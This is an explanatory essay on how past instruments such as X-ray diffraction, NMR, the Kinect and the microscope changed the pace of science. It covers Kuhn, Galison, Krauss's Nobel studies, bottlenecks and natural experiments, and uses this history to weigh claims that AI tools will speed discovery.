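# What past scientific instruments suggest about how far AI tools can speed up discovery

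## What is an instrument revolution, and how would we know that one sped up science?

A scientific instrument is a device, technique or program that lets researchers observe, measure, calculate or make something they otherwise could not, or could only with much more time, effort or money. Telescopes and microscopes are familiar examples, but the definition also includes X-ray crystallography (which locates the atoms in a crystal from how it scatters X-rays), computer simulation, DNA sequencing, and methods with no hardware of their own, such as statistics. An instrument revolution is a lasting change in what a field studies and finds, caused mainly by a new instrument rather than a new theory.

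Leaders of AI companies predict that their systems will bring decades of scientific progress within a few years. New instruments are the closest past comparison, because each one suddenly made one input to research easy to get. The historical record documents how much science sped up afterwards and how long that took, though it is harder to interpret than one might expect.

### Ideas and tools

The best-known account of scientific revolutions, Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), mostly leaves instruments out. Kuhn described a settled science as one whose members share a paradigm, an admired achievement that gives them model problems and solutions. Most research, which he called normal science, consists of solving similar puzzles. Occasionally a result doesn't fit the paradigm. If researchers fail to resolve such an anomaly for long enough, they lose confidence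 in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows when an incompatible paradigm replaces the old one in whole or in part. In the 1770s, for example, chemists held that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier's theory that burning bodies combine with oxygen was incompatible with that belief and replaced it.

Kuhn conceded in his preface that, apart from brief asides, he had said nothing about the role of technological advance. He did not think that including it would change his main theses. Still, two of the asides show what an instrument can and cannot do for its user.

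One example is the discovery of X-rays. In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays when he noticed a screen glowing some distance from his shielded apparatus, though nothing should have made it glow. He spent seven weeks in the laboratory working out the cause. At least one other investigator had already seen such a glow without discovering anything. Many European laboratories owned cathode ray equipment by then, so other physicists had probably been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. After Röntgen announced his result, physicists had to shield familiar equipment with lead and repeat earlier work in which they had not accounted for the rays.

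In the other case, a trusted instrument delayed a discovery. Priestley and Lavoisier both tested their new gas with the standard test for "the goodness of air". They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water, and measured what remained. The new gas left about one volume, as ordinary air did, so both men took it for a form of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost no residue. The test had worked well for years on known gases. Kuhn concluded more generally that choosing an apparatus means making an assumption about what can turn up.

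Kuhn nonetheless treated theory as the main driver of scientific change, and the historian of physics Peter Galison looked for an explanation in Kuhn's training. As Galison recounts in *Practice All the Way Down*, Kuhn spent the war on small-scale work against German radar, much of it writing theoretical reports, and then wrote a thesis that refined an approximation for the properties of metals. He used no new instruments and took no part in the large laboratories that were changing physics. On Galison's account, this background led naturally to a picture of science built "from theory down, not observation up". This biographical explanation leaves open whether the picture is right.

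In *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* (1988), Galison divided science into three layers (theory, experiment and instruments), each with its own continuities and breaks, staggered like the bricks in a wall. A theory can therefore collapse while people in the laboratory go on using the same machines. Galison was objecting to an assumption shared by two earlier views, that one layer always sets the terms for the rest. Philosophers before Kuhn had treated observation as a steadily growing foundation on which theories rose and fell, while Kuhn's generation put theory first and held that when theory broke, observation broke with it. In Galison's account, the laboratory sometimes leads, as it did in the first years of high-temperature superconductors, when theorists had almost nothing to say about the new materials. Sometimes theory runs ahead alone, as string theory did in the 1980s.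 Galison said explicitly that he did not want to replace the rule of theory with technological determinism, the idea that tools drive science.

*What can particle physicists count on?* (1999) outlines Galison's history of particle detectors, in which instruments changed on a different timetable from theory. One line of devices, from the cloud chamber to the bubble chamber, produced pictures of particle tracks. Another, from the Geiger counter to the wire chamber, registered particles electrically and produced statistics. Each line had its own training, techniques and standards of evidence, and the two merged only in the last quarter of the twentieth century. The dates of these changes in detectors do not follow those of quantum mechanics or relativity.

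In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions and about twenty tool-driven ones in the past 500 years. He linked six of the concept-driven revolutions to Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein, and the seventh was quantum mechanics. His two prime examples of tool-driven revolutions were Galileo's use of the telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of large biological molecules, which he named the Crick–Watson revolution. In a talk that Rickard reproduces in *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk*, Dyson gives the same count and says that a concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven one discovers new things that somebody then has to explain.

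Dyson's distinction between tool-driven and concept-driven revolutions is more reliable than his count of them. He said in the talk that he would not attempt a complete list of the tool-driven ones, so nobody can check the figure of twenty or ask what he left out. He also gave no rule for classifying revolutions that depended on both tools and concepts, as the best examples do. Galileo's telescope mattered as much as it did partly because Copernicus had already proposed a theory that it could help test. Dyson was also unfair to Kuhn in saying that he had based his idea of a revolution on quantum mechanics alone, since Kuhn's book draws substantially on Copernicus, Lavoisier and Röntgen. Dyson's ratio of roughly three to one is best taken as the impression of a very well-informed physicist.

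Dyson later took a milder view. He wrote that Kuhn's and Galison's pictures of science are both true but incomplete, and that science needs new concepts as well as new tools, in a passage that the blog post *kuhn and galison* (2019) quotes at length and the quotation site Quotewise attributes to him. He thought the two pictures differed largely in emphasis. He still preferred Galison's, which he admitted was unusual for a theorist.

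The balance between new tools and new theories probably differs between fields. Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist, argued in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* that sciences of complicated things depend more on tools, because their subjects are too complex to calculate from first principles. His evidence came from chemistry, where researchers know the structures of millions of molecules mainly because they measured them. They used X-ray diffraction and nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals a molecule's structure from the way its atomic nuclei absorb radio waves in a magnetic field. When he wrote, predicting how even a simple molecule would pack into a crystal was far harder than growing the crystal by trial and error. He expected advances in tools and theory to alternate, with a run of new tools producing many facts for a new theory to explain. If he is right, new tools should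 matter most in biology and medicine, where researchers also have the least theory to help them interpret their measurements.

### Who does the science

In all the historical cases, people still did the science. With a microscope, for example, they chose what to look at, decided what the image showed, and judged whether it was worth following up. Kuhn observed that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that something is there and what it is. Instruments have greatly helped people see that something is there, but people have mostly had to work out for themselves what it is.

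Some AI systems for research are more like past instruments than others. A narrow AI tool does one kind of research task, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and leaves the rest to people. In that respect it resembles a diffraction apparatus, so the past cases apply to it directly. An autonomous AI scientist is meant to carry out the whole research cycle, from choosing the question to interpreting the result, which no earlier instrument did. Comparing it with the microscope can still be somewhat informative, because its ideas also depend on experiments, trials and other people's work, but the comparison is looser.

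### Four meanings of "faster"

People who say that an instrument made science faster may have any of four things in mind.

People who say an instrument sped up science may simply mean that each measurement takes less money or time, which price lists and laboratory records can usually show. They may also mean that researchers make more measurements, which is easy to count where a public archive collects the results. A lower price doesn't always lead to more measurements, since a laboratory can keep the money it saves.

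They may mean that researchers gain more knowledge in a year. Knowledge is difficult to count, because researchers usually learn less from the thousandth measurement of a familiar kind of object than from the first, and because papers and citations are poor measures of understanding. Lastly, they may mean that more results reach people who use them, as medicines, materials or weather forecasts. These can often be counted, but they arrive late and depend on many things besides the instrument.

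An invented example shows how much the four can diverge. A laboratory is looking for a coating that keeps barnacles off ships. It tests each compound in a dish of seawater to see whether larvae settle on it, then hangs the 20 most promising compounds on panels in a harbour for five years. Each dish test costs $1,000, and the laboratory spends $500,000 on them per round, so it tests 500 compounds. It learns that ten chemical families repel larvae. Two of the 20 compounds tested in the harbour yield a coating that shipowners buy.

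Now a new instrument cuts the price of a dish test a thousandfold, to $1, so the laboratory can test 500,000 compounds for the same money. Many of them are close relatives, so knowledge of the chemistry grows only sixfold, from ten useful families to perhaps 60. The harbour rig still holds 20 panels, and a test at sea still takes five years. Because the laboratory can choose its 20 candidates better, three succeed instead of two, which gives shipowners one extra coating to choose from every five years.

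### The pipeline and its bottleneck

The dish test, the choice of candidates, the harbour trial and the sale form a research pipeline, the chain of steps from a question to a result that people use. The harbour trial is the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole pipeline. The laboratory had more candidates than panels even when dish tests were expensive, so cheaper tests made the queue for the harbour trial longer.

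Cutting the price of the dish test another thousandfold would change almost nothing. A second rig of 20 panels would nearly double the number of new coatings. When one step becomes nearly free, the time and cost of all the others remain. Computer engineers describe this effect with a formula called Amdahl's law.

Speeding up a step other than the slowest can still help. In the example, the dish test helped a little because it improved the quality of the compounds that went into the harbour. How much it can help depends on how well results in the dish predict results in the sea. If larvae behaved exactly the same in a dish as on a hull, the laboratory could fill all 20 panels with compounds that work, and output would rise tenfold with no change to the rig. If the dish were a poor guide, half a million tests would mostly identify compounds that repel larvae in dishes but not on hulls.

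Cheaper tests also leave money for other work. The laboratory could keep testing 500 compounds for $500 and spend the other $499,500 on more panels. Each round would then yield more coatings, but proving the first one would still take five years. At some bottlenecks, more money can increase the number of results without shortening the wait for each, so a claim that research has become "faster" may refer to either one.

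The bottleneck can also move over time. If the harbour rig had been half empty because there were too few candidates, the early price cuts would have sped up the whole project until the rig was full, and further cuts would then have made no difference. An instrument can therefore look revolutionary in its first years and disappointing later, even if the instrument itself hasn't changed. Genome sequencing is the real case most like the barnacle laboratory. The price of reading a human genome has fallen roughly 170,000-fold, but the number of new medicines has not grown by anything close to that factor.

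### Telling whether the instrument did it

Even with a good count of results, it is hard to tell whether an instrument sped up a field, because nobody can observe how the field would have progressed without it. Funders and ambitious students tend to follow a promising new machine, so if a field doubles its output after the machine arrives, some of the increase may come from the extra money and people.

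We can also miss much of an instrument's effect if we measure it only in the field where it started, because instruments move between fields. Galison followed people and equipment from wartime radar to computer memories and then to particle detectors. Jogalekar, in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease* (2010), told a similar story about the physicist Isidor Rabi, who noticed that a beam of particles in a magnetic field absorbed energy sharply at certain frequencies. Chemists and biologists benefited most from this effect, nuclear magnetic resonance, which became one of their two main ways of finding the structure of a molecule.

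The answer can also depend on which dates we choose. Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, relying on X-ray diffraction data. A historian who looked for the effect of X-rays on biology 20 years after Röntgen's discovery would have found little of the revolution that Dyson later named after Crick and Watson.

An instrument may also be used in a discovery without having caused it. Some researchers have counted Nobel-winning discoveries and found that a large share depended on new tools. But laboratories good enough to make such discoveries may also be more likely to get new instruments early.

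## Do new tools cause discoveries or only accompany them?

Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, who studies how science works, made the largest count of prize-winning tools. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) gathered all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in the sciences, including economics, between 1901 and 2022. He classed 149 of them (28%) as discoveries of a method or instrument and the other 384 as experimental findings or theories.

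He checked the original publication for each discovery and recorded whether the work included observations, an experiment or a hypothesis test. He also recorded whether it relied on a new tool, meaning a recent one that nobody had yet applied to the problem. He counted a discovery as opening a field if Google Scholar returned at least 25 results for "field of" followed by the field's name, and if other publications called the discoverer the field's founder. By these measures, the 149 methods involved experiments and opened new fields more often than the other discoveries did.

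Krauss also picked out ten tools that each helped produce at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries. Krauss used some judgement in choosing them, including modern statistics although it never won a prize, and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) rather than the particle detector, partly to have a recent example.

| Tool | What it does | Inventor and workplace | Cost of the first version, in 2025 dollars |
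|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray diffraction (1912) | Locates atoms in crystals | Max von Laue, University of Munich | Under 1,000 |
| Ultracentrifuge (1924) | Separates small particles by spinning them | Theodor Svedberg, Uppsala University | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Modern statistics (1925) | Designs experiments and draws conclusions from data | Ronald Fisher, Rothamsted agricultural institute | Under 1,000 |
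| Particle accelerator (1929) | Drives charged particles to high speeds | Ernest Lawrence, Berkeley | 467 |
| Electrophoresis (1930) | Separates molecules by their movement in an electric field | Arne Tiselius, Uppsala University | Under 1,000 |
| Electron microscope (1933) | Magnifies with electrons instead of light | Ernst Ruska, Technical University of Berlin | About 2,800 |
| Partition chromatography (1941) | Separates the substances in a mixture | Archer Martin and Richard Synge, a wool industry laboratory | Under 1,000 |
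| Nuclear magnetic resonance (1946) | Reveals the structure of molecules | Felix Bloch, Stanford, and Edward Purcell, Harvard | 7,379 (Bloch's) |
| Maser, later the laser (1954) | Produces concentrated beams of microwaves or light | Charles Townes, Columbia | 5,944 |
| PCR (1985) | Copies a small DNA sample millions of times | Kary Mullis, the biotech company Cetus | Under 1,000 |

The costs are very low, but they mostly cover parts. For statistics, Krauss counts little more than Fisher's calculator and leaves out Fisher's salary. A first prototype also needs much more work before other people can use it. Lawrence's scaled-up accelerators cost about $46,750 in today's money, a hundred times as much as his first, and Svedberg raised about $123,700 in 1924 to extend his work on the centrifuge.

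The inventors were 34 years old on average, compared with 39 for other Nobel-winning discoverers. Four of the ten tools came from professors, and three were part of a doctoral thesis. Krauss also stresses that only three came from universities in the world's top 50, but he used a ranking from 2021. By that standard, the University of Munich in 1912 counts as a low-profile university, although Röntgen held its chair of experimental physics at the time.

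Most of the inventors set out to fix something that annoyed them about an existing tool. Tiselius developed electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge separated proteins poorly, and Ruska wanted to get past the limit that the wavelength of visible light sets on an ordinary microscope. Townes was an exception because he had no particular use for the maser in mind. Krauss takes this history as evidence against the view that theory leads science.

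An earlier study, Krauss's *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), used a wider sample of 761 discoveries. These included 228 that had not won a Nobel Prize, many of them older, from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. Only 71% of the 761 involved all three parts of the method that textbooks commonly teach (observation, experiment and hypothesis testing). But every Nobel-winning discovery used what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument, and 62% of the full sample used statistical methods.

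But his definition of "sophisticated" is very wide, covering any shareable technique that extends the senses or the mind, including mathematics. Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes and John Nash's work on equilibrium in games therefore both qualify. Since the definition counts even theorists as tool users, the 100% share is hardly surprising.

In an earlier and simpler count, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald used the Nobel Foundation's press releases to sort the prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011 into awards for method and awards for theory (*There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method*, 2012). He counted 63 for method and 14 for theory. Theory's share was highest in physics, with 8 of 28 awards, and lowest in medicine, with 2 of 23. Greenwald judged that 29% of the method awards went to people who had used an existing method rather than created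 one.

Greenwald put 82% of prizes under method and Krauss 28%. They covered different years, but most of the gap probably comes from their categories. Greenwald had no separate category for the discovery of a thing or an effect, so his method prizes include the detection of the neutrino, the accelerating expansion of the universe, fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules) and giant magnetoresistance (a large change in the electrical resistance of some layered materials near a magnet). *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) lists the last two as discoveries that were not methods. The prizes can even support Kuhn, who put theory first. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, examined 53 years of physics prizes and found that they fit Kuhn's distinction between two types of discovery.

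### The missing failures

Even with better categories, Krauss's sample would include only successes, because prizes select for them. To learn whether a new tool makes discoveries more likely, we would have to start with all the new tools of, say, the 1930s and count how many led to discoveries. Krauss instead compares prize-winning tools with other prize-winning discoveries. His ten tools would look the same whether cheap prototypes by young researchers often become great instruments or thousands of such prototypes were built and nearly all failed.

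He concedes part of this, writing that many new methods are too limited to survive and that we see only those that reach publication. Yet he claims that the likelihood of discoveries rises sharply once somebody develops a major new tool. Nobody can estimate how sharply without data on the methods that failed. The claim is also somewhat circular if a tool is called "major" because it led to discoveries.

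A related difficulty is that even if every Nobel-winning discovery relied on a sophisticated method, so did almost every forgotten paper in the same journals. Krauss (2024), in *Science of science*, nonetheless builds a general theory on the idea that new methods drive science, and has since published a book on it, *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026). One of his arguments is that groundbreaking work has come from large and small teams, with generous funding and with little, but always with scientific methods. That is a good reason to think methods are necessary, but a factor that is always present can't explain why one laboratory made a discovery and its neighbour didn't, or why the discovery came in 1950 and not in 1930.

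Tools and discoveries may also have a common cause, since strong laboratories tend to produce both. Krauss names the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and Bell Labs in the United States as the two most prolific sources of new methods in history. Researchers at the Cavendish built the cloud chamber and the mass spectrograph, and James Chadwick discovered the neutron there. Some of the discoveries might have come without the new instruments.

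Krauss's best reply concerns timing. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), he looked at more than 750 major discoveries, about one in six of which reportedly involved luck. He argues that the lucky discoveries generally followed soon after a new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. This timing strengthens his case, because a tool could explain why a discovery happened when it did only if the tool was new at the time.

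Still, Krauss starts from discoveries and looks back for the tools behind them, and new tools appear so often that this search should turn up a fairly recent one for almost any discovery. His X-ray example also fits his argument poorly. He credits the discharge tube with revealing X-rays, but physicists had been using such tubes for some twenty years before Röntgen noticed his glowing screen in 1895. Krauss is right that others could have made the discovery, but the tube doesn't explain why none of them did so earlier.

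The argument also has a logical gap. If anyone with the right tool could have made a discovery, then the discoverer was replaceable, but the tool may have been replaceable too. Researchers might have reached the same finding a few years later with a different instrument.

### More papers about methods

Counting ordinary papers avoids the bias towards prize-winners. Krauss and colleagues took 3,117,335 articles from the Web of Science, a large citation database, published between 1980 and 2019 in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences and engineering. They sampled papers at five citation levels, from the top 1% to the bottom 1%, and looked for those whose main contribution was a new method.

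Krauss and colleagues trained a program to sort three million papers, which were too many for anyone to read. They chose ten pairs of journals, each pairing a methods journal with a general one in the same field, such as the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods* with the *Journal of Neuroscience*. The program used about 180,000 titles and abstracts to learn which words distinguish the two kinds. It classified 93.9% of test papers correctly. Krauss and colleagues acknowledge that it can still misclassify some papers, such as a theoretical paper that introduces a statistical model.

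Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann found that the share of methods papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to about 40% in 2019. The share rose in every broad discipline and at every level of citation, but not at a steady rate. The published version of the study, *The rise of methods-driven science* (2026), reports that among the most-cited 1% of papers the share grew by 0.11 percentage points a year until the late 1980s and by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. They attribute the jump to cheap personal computers, statistical software, digital laboratory equipment, the World Wide Web and the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA.

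The genome project began in 1990 and the Web in 1991, too late to set off a rise that started in 1988. The jump may also come from a change in the data. The Web of Science began to carry abstracts for most papers only around 1991, and a program that searches abstracts will find more signs of a new method when abstracts are available. Krauss and colleagues report excluding papers with missing titles, abstracts or dates, which made up less than 3% of the total, and this counts against the suspicion. They repeated the analysis with a second database, Scopus, but its coverage is comprehensive only from the mid-1990s, so it can't confirm an earlier jump, and the evidence for the long rise looks stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

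Krauss and colleagues write that computing and digital instruments greatly increased scientific productivity, but they measured only what kind of papers scientists published. In *Science is getting harder*, the economist Matt Clancy explains why papers are a poor guide to discoveries. Scientists have strong incentives to publish, and editors and reviewers decide what is publishable, so scientists who make fewer big discoveries may write more papers about small ones.

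New methods can make this worse. *Is scientific reform an unwinnable arms race?* (Munafò and Davey Smith, 2026) argues that researchers in epidemiology and other fields have often used methods meant to improve research to publish for the sake of publishing, and that journals are now swamped with manuscripts of little or no scholarly value. The share of methods papers rose, but the output of useful results did not obviously rise with it. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, for example, fell for most of the period.

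### Tools that arrived by accident

Economists can better separate cause from coincidence by looking for a natural experiment, a real event that changes conditions for some people but not others. If some people got a tool first by accident, their talent and money are less likely to explain what they did with it.

NASA's Landsat satellites, first launched in 1972, provide one such case. Technical failures and clouds left gaps in their coverage, so some regions had usable images well before others. Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, used these gaps to study gold exploration. Mining companies had no control over the gaps, so he could compare discoveries in regions that had images with discoveries in regions that did not yet have them.

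Nagaraj found that the images nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries. In a later version of the paper, he reported that the gains came especially from junior companies (the industry's smaller firms) and from regions with strong local institutions. New entrants' market share rose from about 10% to 25%.

Counts of gold deposits are harder to inflate than counts of papers, although finding gold is different from developing a scientific theory. But the gold was already in the ground, and companies may have found some of the extra deposits ten years later without the images. In that case, the images changed when people found gold more than how much they would eventually find. The role of local institutions also suggests that the images had limited value by themselves, since a company that spots a promising rock formation still needs permission to drill and some confidence that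 it can keep what it finds.

Nagaraj and co-authors studied what happened when scientists gained better access to Landsat satellite images, in work that The Living Library summarises in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*. The satellites stayed the same, so the comparison concerns access rather than invention. Easier access led to a large increase in the quantity and quality of research. Scientists with fewer resources entered the field in disproportionate numbers, and the research became more diverse.

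Biologists have seen something similar with shared living materials. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, cite two earlier studies as evidence that open access to research tools can have a democratising effect. Furman and Stern (2011) found that researchers built more on papers associated with cell lines and other materials after those materials moved into a public collection. Murray and colleagues (2016) found that follow-up research increased after agreements in the late 1990s let American academics get genetically engineered mice on easier terms. Much of the increase came from newcomers and new lines of work.

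Furman and Teodoridis studied the Kinect, a $150 sensor that Microsoft launched on 4 November 2010 to let people control Xbox games by moving their bodies. An electronics company immediately offered a cash prize for free software that would connect the sensor to other machines. Héctor Martín, a Spanish student, won it a week later.

The Kinect mattered to researchers who were teaching computers to follow movement. They had been using ordinary cameras, or three-dimensional ones that cost $10,000 to $20,000, and writing their own programs to clean up the images and track movement. The Kinect did much of that work automatically and well enough for a novice to use the results, though it worked poorly in bright sunlight. Its usefulness to science surprised even Microsoft, which had at first threatened the hackers with the police, so laboratories could hardly have planned for it.

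Furman and Teodoridis used a large database of papers in computing and electrical engineering to compare researchers' output in the four years before the launch and the four years after. They matched each group with researchers who did not work on motion sensing but were similar in earlier output, number of co-authors, range of topics and, for newcomers, how close their past collaborators' work was to the field. Specialists, who had already published on motion sensing, wrote 9% more papers than their matches. Newcomers, who took up the subject only after the launch, wrote 65% more than theirs. On average, newcomers went from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their matches fell from 1.09 to 1.02.

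The direction of research also changed. Furman and Teodoridis used software to group papers into topics by the words in their abstracts. Newcomers went from 2.75 topics a year to 3.91, while the researchers they were matched with stayed at about 2.7. One newcomer who had worked on sound waves began combining audio with video to detect seizures in infants. Specialists branched out less, but one adapted computer vision methods to diagnose malaria. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that the cheap sensor also changed the make-up of teams, reducing their need for motion-sensing specialists and making it easier to involve specialists from other areas.

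The 65% figure for newcomers is probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis identified newcomers by what they did after the launch, and the more papers somebody writes, the more likely it is that at least one involves motion sensing. Some people may therefore have counted as newcomers because they were having productive years. Matching on earlier output doesn't remove this problem. Newcomers also wrote more papers unrelated to motion sensing. Furman and Teodoridis see this as a wider benefit of the Kinect, but we would also expect it if the newcomers were busier than their matches.

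The 9% figure for specialists is more trustworthy, because they had entered the field before anyone knew about the Kinect. It is also surprisingly small, given that the price of a three-dimensional camera had fallen roughly a hundredfold and the Kinect did part of the programming. Furman and Teodoridis think the lower price made little difference to specialists, because a camera was a minor part of a laboratory's costs, and that the time saved on programming mattered more. Specialists still had to choose a problem, build something around the sensor, test it and write it up.

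## Why did the microscope take so long to transform biology?

The Kinect changed what its new users worked on within four years, but the microscope took far longer to change biology. In 1665 Robert Hooke, who ran experiments for the Royal Society in London, published *Micrographia*, a book about insects, plants and everyday objects seen under a microscope. In it he named the tiny boxes he saw in cork "cells". Biologists took about another 170 years to conclude that plants and animals consist of cells, and proof that microbes cause disease came even later.

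| Year | Event | Years after *Micrographia* |
|---|---|---|
| 1665 | Hooke describes cells in cork | 0 |
| 1676 | Antoni van Leeuwenhoek reports microbes in detail | 11 |
| 1830 | Joseph Jackson Lister explains how to combine lenses without blurring the image | 165 |
| 1838–39 | Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann propose cell theory | 173–174 |
| 1876 | Robert Koch shows that a bacterium causes anthrax | 211 |
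| 1882 | Koch identifies the bacterium that causes tuberculosis | 217 |

Cell theory followed Lister's paper within a decade, which suggests that poor lenses had delayed it. Germ theory came more than 40 years after the paper, so it must have depended on other things as well.

### Microbes that few others could see

Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, first mentioned "little animalcules" in a letter to the Royal Society in September 1674. The Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, had been publishing nearly everything Leeuwenhoek sent. He published only three of the next twelve letters, none of them about the animalcules, according to the biochemist Nick Lane's commentary *The unseen world* (2015). In October 1676 Leeuwenhoek sent a long, diary-like defence of his findings, which Oldenburg shortened and published the following year. Leeuwenhoek's later calculations put the smallest creatures at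 under 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so they were bacteria.

Few people could check Leeuwenhoek's reports of animalcules. He sent statements from eight respectable witnesses, including a minister, a notary and a barrister, but refused all his life to explain his methods. The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried to repeat the observations for the Royal Society and failed. Hooke succeeded in 1677, on his third attempt, and showed the animalcules to the fellows.

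Leeuwenhoek's microscopes used a single lens. Such a lens magnifies roughly 250/*f* times, where *f* is its focal length in millimetres and 250 mm is about the closest distance at which an adult can comfortably look at something. He made more than 500 microscopes, and *The microscopes of Antoni van Leeuwenhoek* (van Zuylen, 1981) measured the nine then known. The strongest magnified 266 times, so its focal length must have been slightly under a millimetre. A lens like that is a tiny, steeply curved bead of glass. The user has to hold it almost against the eye, with the specimen almost touching the other side, and sees only a small, dim area.

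Hooke had described how to make such lenses. He wrote in 1678 that they gave a clearer image than a microscope with two lenses, but that he found them "offensive to my eye", so he left them alone. Lane points out that later microscopists inherited Hooke's dislike of single lenses without his appreciation of them. Leeuwenhoek saw no use in a school for lens grinders because he thought not one man in a thousand was capable of the work.

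Leeuwenhoek's lenses were good enough to show bacteria in the 1670s. In 1981 the microscopist Brian Ford found some of Leeuwenhoek's original specimens in the Royal Society's library. He photographed them through one of the surviving microscopes and made out details smaller than a micrometre. But Leeuwenhoek did not pass on his ability to see bacteria. In the 1750s Linnaeus, who was classifying all known life, put microbes among the worms in a group he called Chaos, and most of Leeuwenhoek's discoveries were forgotten until the nineteenth century.

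### What a poor lens does to an image

Most people preferred the compound microscope, in which a lens near the specimen (the objective) forms an enlarged image and a second lens (the eyepiece) enlarges it again. Because two lenses share the magnification, they can be bigger and the user can sit comfortably. But the eyepiece also enlarges every fault in the objective's image.

One fault is chromatic aberration. Glass bends blue light more than red, so a simple lens focuses blue light at a shorter distance, and coloured fringes appear around every edge. Another is spherical aberration, which occurs even with light of a single colour. A lens with spherical surfaces bends the rays near its rim too strongly, so they meet closer to the lens than the rays through its middle, and no position of the eyepiece gives a sharp image. A related defect, coma, smears off-centre points into comet shapes.

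All three defects get worse as lenses get stronger. Makers hid them by putting a small opening behind the objective to block the rays from the rim of the lens. *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology* (Bracegirdle, 1977) explains that the narrower cone of light also showed less detail, because light spreads out after passing through a small opening and turns every point into a little disc. In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards mistook an effect of his microscope for the structure of tissue, reporting that all animal tissues consisted of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across.

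Telescope makers had overcome the colour fringes by 1760. They joined a convex lens of crown glass to a concave lens of flint glass, which spreads colours more strongly, so that their colour errors cancelled out. The much smaller lenses of a microscope were harder to correct this way. Even when makers managed it, spherical aberration remained, and in 1824 the physicist Augustin Fresnel found that the newest colour-corrected microscopes were no better than the old ones above a magnification of 200.

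Lister, a London wine merchant who worked on lenses in his spare time, found out how to deal with both. He borrowed a set of five colour-corrected lenses made in Munich and tried them in many combinations. His 1830 paper to the Royal Society, *On Some Properties in Achromatic Object-Glasses*, reports that only two of these gave a really fine image. He also noticed that some combinations smeared points outwards from the centre of the view and others inwards.

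Lister traced both observations to one property. A corrected pair of lenses has two points in front of it, one near and one far, from which light passes through without spherical aberration. He put the specimen at the near point of the front pair and positioned the back pair so that light reached it as if from its own far point. The combination had no spherical aberration and magnified more than either pair alone. The coma disappeared too, because the front pair, used at its near point, smeared the image inwards and the back pair, used at its far point, smeared it outwards.

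Before Lister gave them a rule that any skilled optician could follow, makers relied heavily on trial and error, and adjusting a lens to reduce one fault often made another worse. By 1840, Bracegirdle writes, anyone who wanted a microscope for serious research could easily buy one. Good workmanship also mattered. The objective that survives with Lister's own microscope of 1826 has the same arrangement of lenses as one that the Dutchman François Beeldsnijder made in about 1791, but it performs as well as a modern objective of similar power. (Bracegirdle assumes that a stronger one, built on the new principle, has gone missing.) In 1827 Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin published a study of blood and animal tissues. They reported fibres in muscle and found none of the globules that earlier observers had described.

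Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with the Zeiss optical company in Jena, showed in 1873 that even a perfect lens has a limit. The smallest distance *d* at which two details still look separate is

*d* = λ / (2*n* sin θ)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, *n* measures how strongly the material between the specimen and the lens bends light (1 for air, about 1.5 for oil), and θ is half the angle of the cone of light that enters the lens. Lister's best trial combination took in a cone of 50°, so θ was 25°. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, *d* is 0.55 / (2 × 1 × 0.42), or about 0.65 micrometres. Many bacteria are one or two micrometres long, so such a lens could at best show their outlines. The best later lenses used oil and a much wider cone, which reduced *d* to about 0.2 micrometres.

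### Was the eighteenth century idle?

Nineteenth-century doctors usually blamed the delay on poor lenses. In *The Cellular Theory* (1868), Stein said that imperfect instruments had caused so much confusion that early microscopy was of little value to medicine. Many historians have also described a decline in the microscope's use. Fournier's *The fabric of life* (1996) studies five pioneers of microscopy, after whom the instrument fell into disuse. Hooke complained in the 1690s that, apart from Leeuwenhoek, people used microscopes only for amusement.

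The historian Marc Ratcliff thinks this story is badly wrong. For *The quest for the invisible* (2009), he searched library catalogues and 100 eighteenth-century journals and listed 2,900 titles, including many articles that historians had never discussed. His doctoral thesis, *Europe and the Microscope in the Enlightenment* (2001), identified three waves of research on microscopic animals. The first ended with Louis Joblot's work in Paris in 1718. The second began in the 1740s, when Abraham Trembley experimented on the polyp, a small freshwater animal that regrows after being cut up. In the third, between 1760 and 1790, Otto Friedrich Müller classified microscopic organisms in Denmark.

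Ratcliff also has an explanation for the quiet decades after 1720. Craftsmen built each microscope individually, so no two were quite alike, and two people could not look through one at the same time. Naturalists therefore could not tell whether a colleague who failed to see something had a worse microscope or better judgement. He argues that they deliberately stopped studying the smallest objects until they had better ways of describing their methods and findings. In the meantime, in his view, they studied seeds and insects, which everyone could see, and worked out what should count as a real observation.

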